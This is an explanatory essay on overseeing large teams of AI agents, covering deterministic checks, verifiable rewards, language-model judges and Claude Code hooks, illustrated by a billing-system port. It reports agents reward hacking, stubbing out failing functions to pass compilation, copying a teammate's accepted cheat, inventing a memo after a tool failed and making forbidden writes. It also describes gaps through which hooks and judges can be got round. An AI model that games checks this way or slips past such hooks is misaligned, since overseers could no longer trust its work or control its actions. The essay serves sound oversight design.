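# Overseeing large teams of AI agents with deterministic checks, verifiable rewards and language-model judges

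## Agents, teams and the three kinds of check

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a database. After each call, the model reads the output and chooses its next step, until it stops and hands over its work. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

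A run leaves two things to inspect, a transcript and a deliverable. The transcript records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order, along with its written reasoning if the operator keeps it. The deliverable is the files, code or changed system state that the agent hands over at the end. The two don't always match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports a reservation in its last message, but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

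A team is several agents working on parts of one job. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others, the workers. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the search, starts three to five workers in parallel, collects their findings and decides whether to send out more. Other teams are far larger. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, in which hundreds of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, writes that planner agents explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. After nearly a week, the team had written over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. A person reading one line per second would need about seven working weeks to read the code once, not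 counting the agents' transcripts.

### Too much work, or too hard

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the difficulty as a shortage of time, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's training score would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can then score well by pushing the mess under the rug.

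*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervising systems that may outperform people at the task itself. More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the experiment, people answered exam questions outside their expertise and questions about a long story they had too little time to read, with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. So an unreliable model can still help a person judge answers, at least on multiple-choice questions.

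The two difficulties call for different remedies, and Ye and Benton (2026) distinguish between them in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They study work that experts can judge well but that models produce too quickly and in too great a quantity for experts to review it all. In one test, a weak model graded everything, and a stronger model, standing in for a human expert, periodically corrected it. Training on those grades matched training on the expert's own grades, with a tenth as many expert samples. Much of a coding team's output is work of this kind, since an experienced engineer can review any one of a browser's thousand files but not all of them.

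Human review did not keep up with output at a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so there was no clear sign of more broken code, though reversals are a coarse measure. This company's output still came from people using AI tools, whereas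 a team of agents that creates its own tasks doesn't have to wait for a developer to think of the next one.

Asking a person to approve each step doesn't solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention. The remaining option is to hand most of the checking to programs and other models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a rapidly spreading solution, but notes that cheap AI judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

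### One refund, three checks

Even a small task can need more than one kind of check. Anthropic outlines an evaluation in which a support agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. The company has rules about refunds, the customer wants the money, and the agent has to explain the outcome decently.

The rules suit a deterministic check, which is a program that calls no model and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It checks the agent's tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund was 100 or less.

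Once the agent has finished, a program can query the company's database to check whether the refund is marked as processed and the ticket as resolved. If a developer uses the result to train the model, say 1 for yes and 0 for no, it becomes a verifiable reward, meaning a training score that a program computes from the outcome. The program that computes the score is normally a deterministic check too. The score has a separate name because it is used to train the model.

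The remaining checks cover the conversation, including whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. A program that searched for the word "sorry" would pass a canned apology and fail a kind reply that lacked the word. For these checks, the evaluation uses a judge, a language model that grades an agent's work. The judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for one task, and marks each criterion as met or unmet.

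An agent can write a warm, clear message and never send the money. A judge would miss this unless it had access to the database, where no payment would be recorded. An agent can also send the money, just as warmly, to someone whose identity it never verified, and a database check for the payment would pass. Anthropic's comparison of the methods explains why developers don't use a judge for everything. Judges can handle open-ended work, but they cost more than programs, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid work that departs from the expected pattern.

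### Blocking, scoring and auditing

The same check can do quite different jobs depending on when it runs.

A check can block a step while work is under way. The usual device is a hook, which is code that runs automatically at a fixed point in an agent's work and can allow the step, block it or return it for correction. In the refund task, a hook would sit between the agent and the payment system and stop any payment above the limit. Only this use of a check prevents the harm. However, the hook must respond quickly, and it has no information about what the agent will do next.

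A check can score results in training. The score comes after the action, so it can't prevent that action, which usually takes place in a simulated company with no real customers. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well, including things the designer never meant to reward.

Or it can audit the work afterwards. The auditor, which may be a program, a judge or a person, has the complete transcript and deliverable, and as much time as the budget allows. By then the money has gone out, but an audit can still find errors that the hooks let through and give some idea of how common they are.

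These uses overlap in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "judge model" for both models that supply rewards in training and models that monitor a system in deployment, because people want many of the same properties from them.

The scores used in training have changed over the past decade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from human ratings. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one with the better behaviour. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the score for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Developers later trained chat assistants in the same way. For mathematics and code, they could replace the learned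 predictor with a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a known solution. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, cameronrwolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to that change, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned predictor and so allows longer training. Most work can't be checked this way, so developers began to use rubrics. cameronrwolfe describes an early experiment on medical and scientific questions in which one model wrote 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question and another graded answers against them to produce the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that rubrics complement verifiable rewards and cites a study in which a mixture of the two beat either alone. But rubric-based rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model doing the grading, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*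 (2026) notes.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any check can wrongly accept incorrect or forbidden work (a false accept) or wrongly reject correct work (a false reject).

| | The check passes it | The check fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is correct and allowed** | Correct pass | **False reject.** The agent refunds the customer by a permitted route, but the program looks only for the usual one. |
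| **The work is wrong or forbidden** | **False accept.** The database shows a processed refund, but the money went to the wrong customer. | Correct fail |

How a case is sorted into this table depends on what "correct" means, and people can disagree about that. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. Anthropic regards the failure as a limit of the test, though the airline might disagree.

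Some false accepts are accidents, but others come from reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting how the work is graded instead of doing the task. Two kinds of test help against it. A hidden test is one the agent cannot read or run while it works, so it cannot write code to fit that test. A canary case is a planted test case that no honest agent can pass, so a pass is evidence of cheating. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed something close to this under the name "trip wires", but cautioned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize one and avoid it.

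The two error rates have different denominators, so the share of rejections that are mistakes depends on how much of the work is bad. Suppose a team hands in 1,000 deliverables, 100 of them bad, and a check passes 10% of bad work and fails 5% of good work. It lets through 10 bad deliverables and rejects 135, of which 45 were good. If the team improves and only 20 of the 1,000 are bad, the same check, with the same error rates, lets through 2 bad deliverables and rejects 67, of which 49, or most, were good.

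How much each error matters depends on the use. A hook that wrongly blocks a step can delay a worker and any others waiting for its part. In training, false accepts are particularly dangerous because the model learns to produce more of them. In an audit, many false rejects waste the time of the few people available to read. Designers can change the balance between false accepts and false rejects by combining checks differently. Under a veto rule, for example, a deterministic rejection stands even when the judge approves, so fewer bad deliverables get through, but the judge can't overturn the deterministic check's false rejects.

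### Why a team is harder than the same number of separate agents

A team of three hundred agents may have only one person waiting for its results, while three hundred agents doing unrelated jobs will often have three hundred, each of whom knows what they asked for. A team also produces more to read per job, since plans, assignments and messages between agents come on top of the work. Anthropic found that single agents used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

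The parts also depend on each other. If a job needs 200 parts, each has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 200 will be right only about 13% of the time. Real errors are often not independent, because one bad decision by the orchestrator can cause flaws in a hundred parts. Other failures appear only when the parts are considered together. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave its workers a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker researched the car-chip crisis of 2021, and two others covered the same ground on 2025 supply chains. Each report could have been accurate, and a judge that graded them one at a time might have passed them all. Lin describes a similar failure in a version of the Cursor team that had no hierarchy, where the agents made small, safe changes and worked for long periods without progress.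 Tests on each change would not have revealed that the agents were avoiding the difficult tasks.

Finally, agents in a team read each other's work through a shared record, which is any file, library or message channel that shows them what others produced and how it was graded. Without one, they would repeat each other's work. But after a false accept, the record also gives other agents a bad example to follow. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. However, one of the models tested never copied the cheat.

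## Dividing the work and choosing a check for each requirement

From here on, the running example is an invented project. A company wants to port its billing system, which means rewriting it in another programming language without changing its behaviour. The system has 2,000 modules, each a file of code with one job, such as working out sales tax or adding up an invoice. Each of 200 agents ports ten modules, and the team then writes a migration report telling the company's managers what changed and what could go wrong. The agents get 70% of the modules right at the first attempt, leaving 600 wrong. Nobody knows in advance which modules are wrong or will read all 2,000 to find out.

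### Splitting the job into tasks

A task is only useful for oversight if someone can accept or reject its result before the rest of the job is finished. This can be hard when each task is one module, the obvious way to divide the work, because modules depend on each other. The new invoice module calls the tax module, and the new tax module may not exist yet. One solution is to have the new invoice module call the old tax module until the new one is ready. This takes extra connecting code that someone has to delete later, but it lets a check run on each module as soon as it arrives.

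The task description also has to include everything the check tests for. Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same result. It cites a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own. In the billing project, the orchestrator would probably write all 2,000 descriptions from one template, so one such omission could cause hundreds of false rejects.

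To catch such mistakes early, Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution, a working result that passes every check. If no attempt at a task passes, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent. In a port, the old module still works, so it is close to a reference solution. If it fails a test of its behaviour, either the test is wrong or the module has an old bug, and a person has to decide which.

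Some requirements don't belong to any single module, so they need their own tasks and checks. For example, the month-end billing run has to work with all the new modules together, and the report has to agree with the code.

### Sorting the requirements

Once the tasks exist, the next job is to go through the requirements and ask how much of each one a program can decide.

| Who can decide | Requirement | The program's part | What remains |
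|---|---|---|---|
| A program | The new module compiles | All of it | Nothing |
| A program | The worker changed only its own module | Compare the changed files with the assignment | Nothing |
| A program | The report gives the right number of ported modules | Compare the figure with a count from the code | Nothing |
| A program, in part | The new module behaves like the old one | Compare their outputs on recorded invoices | Cases that the recorded invoices don't cover |
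| A program, in part | The system's logs contain no customer data | Search for card numbers and other fixed patterns | Personal details in free text |
| A program, in part | The report lists every known difference | Look for an entry for each difference in the test results | Whether each entry describes the difference correctly |
| A judge or a person | Another engineer could maintain the code | Very little, perhaps the length of functions | Whether the structure and names make sense |
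| A judge or a person | A finance manager could act on the report's warnings | Very little, perhaps that a section on risks exists | Whether the explanation is clear and complete |

Requirements that a program can only partly check cause the most trouble. A test named "behaves like the old module" may compare the new module with the old one on 500 invoices, none of which includes a refund in a foreign currency. People then assume that a pass means the whole requirement is met. It's safer to split such a requirement in two, so that a program checks one part under an accurate name ("same totals on 500 recorded invoices") and a language-model judge or a person checks the rest.

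Anthropic's example of a coding task divides in much the same way. The agent must fix a login system that lets people in with an empty password. Tests try an empty password and a missing one, another program checks the security log for the blocked attempt, and standard tools scan the code for known kinds of error. A judge with a rubric grades the quality of the code. Anthropic says it included every type of check for illustration, and that most real coding evaluations use little beyond tests for correctness and a rubric for quality.

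Replacing a requirement with something measurable moves it up the table, but can change what is required. "No function longer than 60 lines" is easier to check than "another engineer could maintain the code", but a worker can satisfy it by splitting one confusing function into three confusing functions.

### Who should write the tests

A worker shouldn't write the tests that decide whether its own module passes. It could write tests that are too easy, and even an honest worker could repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests. Suppose the old code rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, and a worker misreads this as always rounding up. It writes the mistake into the new module, then writes a test that expects rounding up, and the module passes. If 200 of the 600 wrong modules are wrong because of a similar misreading, all 200 could pass the workers' own tests.

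In a port, the best source of tests is the old system. A program can run past invoices through it and record the results, so the tests don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Tests that people wrote before the project began are valuable for the same reason. Where neither exists, a separate agent can write tests from the requirements and the old code, with no access to the new module. That agent may also misread the old code, but the error gets through only if the agent that wrote the module makes the same mistake, which is more likely when both run on the same model. Workers can still write tests for their own use, as long as those tests don't count towards acceptance and the workers can't edit the acceptance tests.

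Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a similar separation for code review. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Sumner, its creator, used many instances of the model Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. At least two other instances reviewed the code each instance wrote. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning, and their only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but could have crashed, because Rust released a piece of memory before the library it was passed to would need it. Sumner didn't compare this arrangement with agents reviewing their own work, so the examples show that separate reviewers find real bugs, but not how many more they find.

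### Breaking a judgment into facts

Some requirements that seem to call for judgment are combinations of simpler questions. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a model answers the simpler questions, and a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions holds, combines the answers into a verdict.

In the simplest example, a user plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. The user also requires the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight.

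1. A model breaks the instruction into separate conditions, one for the budget and one for the dates.
2. The system collects the facts it needs from the transcript. An ordinary program reads prices, dates and other structured fields. A model answers yes-or-no questions about anything else, and for each question it gets only the relevant part of the transcript.
3. A model writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs.
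4. The solver, Z3, decides whether the facts meet the conditions.

The agent spent $450 on the flight and $300 on the hotel, so the budget condition holds. The flight lands on 16 March but the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the date condition fails and the solver rejects the trip. A judge that reads the whole transcript at once could easily miss the one-day difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on transcripts from seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the average accuracy across the seven agents.

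| Test set | Judge alone | Judge that writes a Python script | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (risky uses of tools) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (errands such as food orders and travel) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (agents that may invent results when tools fail) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

On Deceivers, even a small judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was more than 90% accurate on transcripts from an agent with 72 billion. In one of these transcripts, the agent had to summarise a PDF, the tool for reading the file failed, and the agent wrote a polished memo anyway. The plain judge labelled this honest. FormalJudge checked whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had given a substantive answer and whether it had told the user about any problem. The answers were yes, yes and no, which counts as deception.

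The 94% probably overstates how well the method works. According to the paper's appendix, a transcript in Deceivers is deceptive if the tools were broken and the agent gave a substantive answer without admitting it. One of FormalJudge's formulas for detecting deception is almost identical to this definition, whereas the plain judge had to infer what would count. The main text instead says that the labels came from a majority vote of three models. One of those was Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, so it was scored partly against its own votes. The competing methods in the table used the same judge and had the same advantage.

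It's also unclear how much the formal proof contributes. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python scripts can't replace it because the scripts are unverified. But in their comparison, the judge had to write a new script for each transcript, without the fixed list of questions. Once the three answers in the PDF case are known, any programming language can combine them correctly. Much of the gain may come from asking better questions, so I wouldn't credit all of it to the solver.

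Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two remaining sources of error. First, the model can turn the instruction into the wrong conditions. In the Paris example, the user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formal condition only requires check-in on that day or later. A booking from 17 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a room on the 16th. Second, the model can get a fact wrong. For example, it may have to judge whether an agent that ends a memo with "some details may need review" has told the user about the problem. The model has to answer yes or no, and the solver treats either answer as certain. If a verdict depends on three such answers, each 97% reliable with independent errors, all three will be right about 91% of the time.

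In the billing project, this approach would suit a requirement such as "the report is honest about failures". A program can list the modules that failed their tests, and a model can check, for each one, whether the report mentions the failure. A judge with a rubric would still have to assess whether the report is clear.

### What two real ports relied on

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner's port took 11 days, with about 64 instances of Claude running at peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is the company's account of its own product.

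Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files. Sumner decided to port everything at once, to avoid temporary connecting code. As a result, none of the new code ran at first, and the only verdicts on it came from other instances of Claude, which compared each new file with the original. The unit of work then changed as more of the program came to life:

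- The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through one package at a time.
- Once everything compiled, they fixed crashes one command at a time.
- Once the commands ran, they fixed failures one test file at a time. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

At the compiler stage, agents were told to get every package to compile, and some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these because it could check only whether the code compiled. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

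The port relied heavily on existing tests. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the new code only when the whole suite passed on all six platforms, after checking by hand that the tests were really running. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the original, but spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions when something went wrong, rather than fixing the code by hand.

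Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One line both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the work was skipped there but not in the developers' version. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. The count of 19 is a minimum, because Sumner published it while the new version was available only as a preview, apart from its use in products such as Claude Code.

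GitHub divided its work differently when it ported the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team moved one component at a time into the live product, making 135 releases during the port. The port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months and cost roughly $120,000 in model use. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of it, spending about three weeks of working time. Each component could be tested in real use before the whole port was finished, but the team had to keep the two languages working together for months.

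Colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Splitting the work into smaller tasks gave GitHub more points at which to stop or reverse a change, but the tasks were still far too large for line-by-line review.

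Both projects had a working program to copy, which many large jobs lack. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as the specification, but that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. A team building a new product would first have to decide what the software should do, and would have no earlier version for a program to check that decision against.

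## Setting hooks that act while the agents work

A worker in the billing port can do damage before it hands in a module. It could overwrite another worker's file, delete the recorded invoices that the tests depend on, or write to the live database instead of a copy. Hooks can stop these actions before they happen. The examples here come from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running Claude as a coding agent.

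### When a hook runs and what it can do

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than 30 events at which Claude Code can run a hook. Five matter most for a team. In the table, a subagent is an agent that another agent starts, and a teammate is a member of a Claude Code "agent team".

| Event | When it fires | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Stops the call |
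| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Sends the agent a message, but the call has already taken effect |
| `SubagentStop` | When a subagent finishes | Keeps the subagent working |
| `TaskCompleted` | When an agent marks a task complete, or a teammate ends its turn with tasks in progress | Leaves the task open |
| `TeammateIdle` | When a teammate is about to go idle | Keeps the teammate working |

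When a hook runs, Claude Code passes it a record of the event. Before a tool call, the record contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the subagent. If a worker is about to edit the sales tax module, the hook gets the file's full path, the old text and the new text. When a subagent stops, the hook gets its last message and the location of its transcript. When an agent completes a task, the hook gets the task's title and sometimes a description. Hooks in the project's settings also run inside subagents, so one hook can cover all 200 workers.

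The hook signals its result mainly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. A 0 means the hook does not block the action, although Claude Code's ordinary permission rules still apply. A 2 blocks the action, and for these events the agent receives the hook's error text as the reason. Any other number normally counts as a malfunction, and the action goes ahead.

Before a tool call, the hook can instead return a more detailed answer that allows the call, denies it, asks a person or postpones the decision. It can also change the arguments, for example to point a database command at a test copy. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other answers.

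### Refusing completion until the tests pass

Anthropic gives a short script for the `TaskCompleted` event. In the billing port, it would work like this:

1. A worker marks the task "Port the sales tax module" as complete.
2. Claude Code runs the script and passes it the task's title.
3. The script runs the project's tests.
4. If they all pass, the script exits with 0 and the task closes.
5. If any fail, the script exits with 2 and an error message telling the worker to fix the failing tests. The task stays open.
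6. The worker changes the code and tries again.

The script needs some changes before 200 agents can use it. It runs every test in the project, so if the workers share one copy of the code, a broken invoice module would stop the sales tax worker from finishing. It should look up the task's module and run only that module's tests. Workers also can't see which tests failed, because Claude Code passes on only standard error and the script sends the test results to standard output. Leaving out the results is useful if the tests are hidden from workers. Otherwise, the script should include the first few failures in its message.

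As with the acceptance tests, workers must not be able to edit the script or the settings that make Claude Code run it. Claude Code normally picks up changes to hook settings during a session, so a worker that can edit the project's settings file may be able to remove the check. An administrator can put the hook in managed settings instead, which project settings can't switch off. The script must also be stored where workers can't edit it.

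### Rule languages and what rules miss

A project with dozens of restrictions needs dozens of scripts, or one long script that is hard to review. Researchers have designed languages for writing these restrictions more compactly, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) briefly describes two, AgentSpec and Progent. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a predicate (the condition to test) and an enforcement (what to do if the condition holds). Progent restricts tool calls through programmable policies about an agent's privileges.

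In plain words, an AgentSpec-style rule for the refund task could be:

- Trigger: the agent calls the refund tool.
- Predicate: the amount is over 100, or the agent hasn't yet verified the customer's identity.
- Enforcement: stop the call and tell the agent which condition it broke.

A hook can enforce the same rule, but it receives one event at a time, so it needs a record of earlier events to check the identity condition. It could search the transcript, but Claude Code writes that file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing. A safer design uses two hooks. One runs after the identity tool and records each success, and the other reads that record before a refund.

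Hooks are good at checking permissions, formats (such as a ticket number at the start of every task title), the order of steps and whether a write occurred. Checking the order is useful because a check of the final database can miss steps taken out of order. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im cites, found that in airline customer service tasks, 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy, even when the final database was correct.

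A hook can't assess the quality of permitted work. A worker with permission to edit the sales tax module can enter the wrong tax rate, and a hook that checks only the file's path will allow the edit.

An agent may also do something forbidden in a way the hook doesn't block. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a hook that stops Claude's editing tools from changing sensitive files, then warns that Claude can still change them with shell commands. Another of Anthropic's examples blocks commands that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but doesn't block `rm -fr`, which does the same thing.

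For strict limits, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system rather than a hook. A sandbox can also restrict which files a command can write to. In the billing port, each worker's sandbox could allow writing only to that worker's modules. When the worker finishes, a hook could then compare all the changed files with the assignment, whichever tool changed them.

Claude Code can also have a model make the decision. A prompt hook sends the event to a model for a single answer. An agent hook, which is still experimental, starts an agent that can read files for up to 50 turns before it decides. Both are in effect language-model judges that run at the same points as other hooks.

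### A judge and a simple rule on the same conversations

Im compared judges with a very simple rule on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can change a company's database. The study used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each domain has a written policy, and in many tasks the agent should refuse the request. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, did each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

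In one of them, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im calls this a premature commitment, referred to here as a forbidden write.

Im scored every conversation in four ways:

- **Benchmark scoring** compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
- **The judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript without the answer key or the policy.
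- **The judge with the policy** is the same model with the company's policy added to its instructions.
- **The rule** compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. It calls no model.

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. Of the 1,007 conversations the benchmark failed, the judge passed 929. Running the judge again would have corrected few of these verdicts, because it was consistently lenient.

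The benchmark could also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the answer key or the automatic verdicts. Working separately, they agreed on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 84% of conversations, whether it made the right decision about changing data in 75%, and whether it followed the policy in 65%. Agreement about the policy rose to 74% after they clarified the criterion, and they settled the remaining differences together. The policy labels are therefore the least reliable of the three.

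The judge passed all 11 forbidden writes in the labelled conversations, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones, and the judge passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. Im also tried GPT-4.1 and a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as judges. The table shows the results with complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
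|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| The rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Im chose the sample partly to cover different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, so these counts aren't estimates for all 2,160 conversations. Within the sample, the policy made little difference to the two older judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it failed most of the good conversations.

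The rule's perfect score on forbidden writes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The rule missed 29 of them, and in 25 of those the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. For example, the rule would allow a refund to the wrong customer. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught more wrong decisions than the rule did, but also failed more good conversations. Im found no significant difference between the two in how often they agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

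Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. The tau2-bench answer key contains this information. A company would have to supply it, and Im suggests doing so for each type of request. That would work for a question about opening hours, which should never change the database, but not for "cancel my booking", where the right answer may depend on the fare and the date. Someone would have to turn those conditions into rules too.

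The information is easier to supply in the billing port, because the orchestrator has a record of each agent's job. An agent that reviews code doesn't need to change it, so a hook could block every write it attempts.

### Why the gates had little effect

The four safeguard settings tested whether gates, which intervene before the agent changes the database, would reduce forbidden writes. A verifier, again GPT-4.1 mini, compared each proposed change with the policy and a digest of the conversation. The settings differed in what happened when the verifier objected:

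| Setting | What happens after an objection |
|---|---|
| No gates | No verifier runs |
| Verification | The gate records the objection, and the change goes ahead |
| Verification and correction | The agent gets up to two more tries, then its last version goes ahead |
| Verification, correction and safe termination | The agent gets the same tries, then the gate blocks the change and ends the conversation |

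Without gates, 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%) contained a forbidden write. Of these, 58 were among the 300 airline conversations and only 2 were among the 240 retail conversations, so the gates had very little to prevent in retail.

Im compared matched pairs of runs, one with no gates and one with all of them. For GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, only the run without gates made a forbidden write in 9 pairs, and only the run with gates did in another 9. For GPT-4.1 mini, the counts were 11 and 4, which favours the gates but could easily be chance (p = 0.12). On the retail tasks, the gates may have done harm. With GPT-4.1, only the run without gates passed the simple rule in 17 pairs, and only the run with gates passed in 4. None of these differences was significant after Im corrected for running eight tests.

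To see what had gone wrong in retail, Im traced two conversations in which the verifier had rejected legitimate requests. The digest included only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If that came to more than 6,000 characters, it kept only the last 8 messages.

In one conversation, the agent tried to change an order, which the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The word "pending" came at character 950 of a database result, so the digest left it out. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the gate then ended the conversation. In the other conversation, the customer had proved their identity early, but the shortened digest no longer included those messages. The agent gave up after three rejections. The judge passed both conversations, even though neither customer got what they asked for.

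About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, so the digest probably lost evidence more often in retail. But Im confirmed the problem only in these two conversations and didn't rerun the experiment with a repaired digest.

Missing evidence explains why the gates blocked good requests, but not why they let forbidden writes through in the airline tasks. One likely reason is the verifier itself, since the same model passed all 11 forbidden writes when it acted as a judge with the policy. The gates also ended only 15 of the 540 conversations that used the strictest setting. Im didn't test a stronger verifier or a deterministic gate, so the result is evidence against this design rather than against gates in general.

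If a team does use a model as a gate, a program should extract the facts the decision depends on, such as the order's status and whether the customer has proved their identity. The model then gets those facts however long the conversation is.

### Endless retries and crashed hooks

A completion hook can leave a worker stuck if its task has a faulty test. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 modules in the billing port have tests that no correct module can pass, and each belongs to a different worker. If workers must finish one module before starting the next, those 20 workers, a tenth of the team, will eventually get stuck. Repeated refusals may also lead workers to fake fixes, such as the empty stand-in functions in the Bun port.

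Anthropic's Claude Code has a partial safeguard against hooks that keep an agent working indefinitely. Hooks can make an agent continue when it finishes its response, but after they have done so eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and lets the agent stop. The count resets to zero whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that edits a file and reruns the tests between attempts could still continue indefinitely. An agent that does reach the limit stops with the condition unmet.

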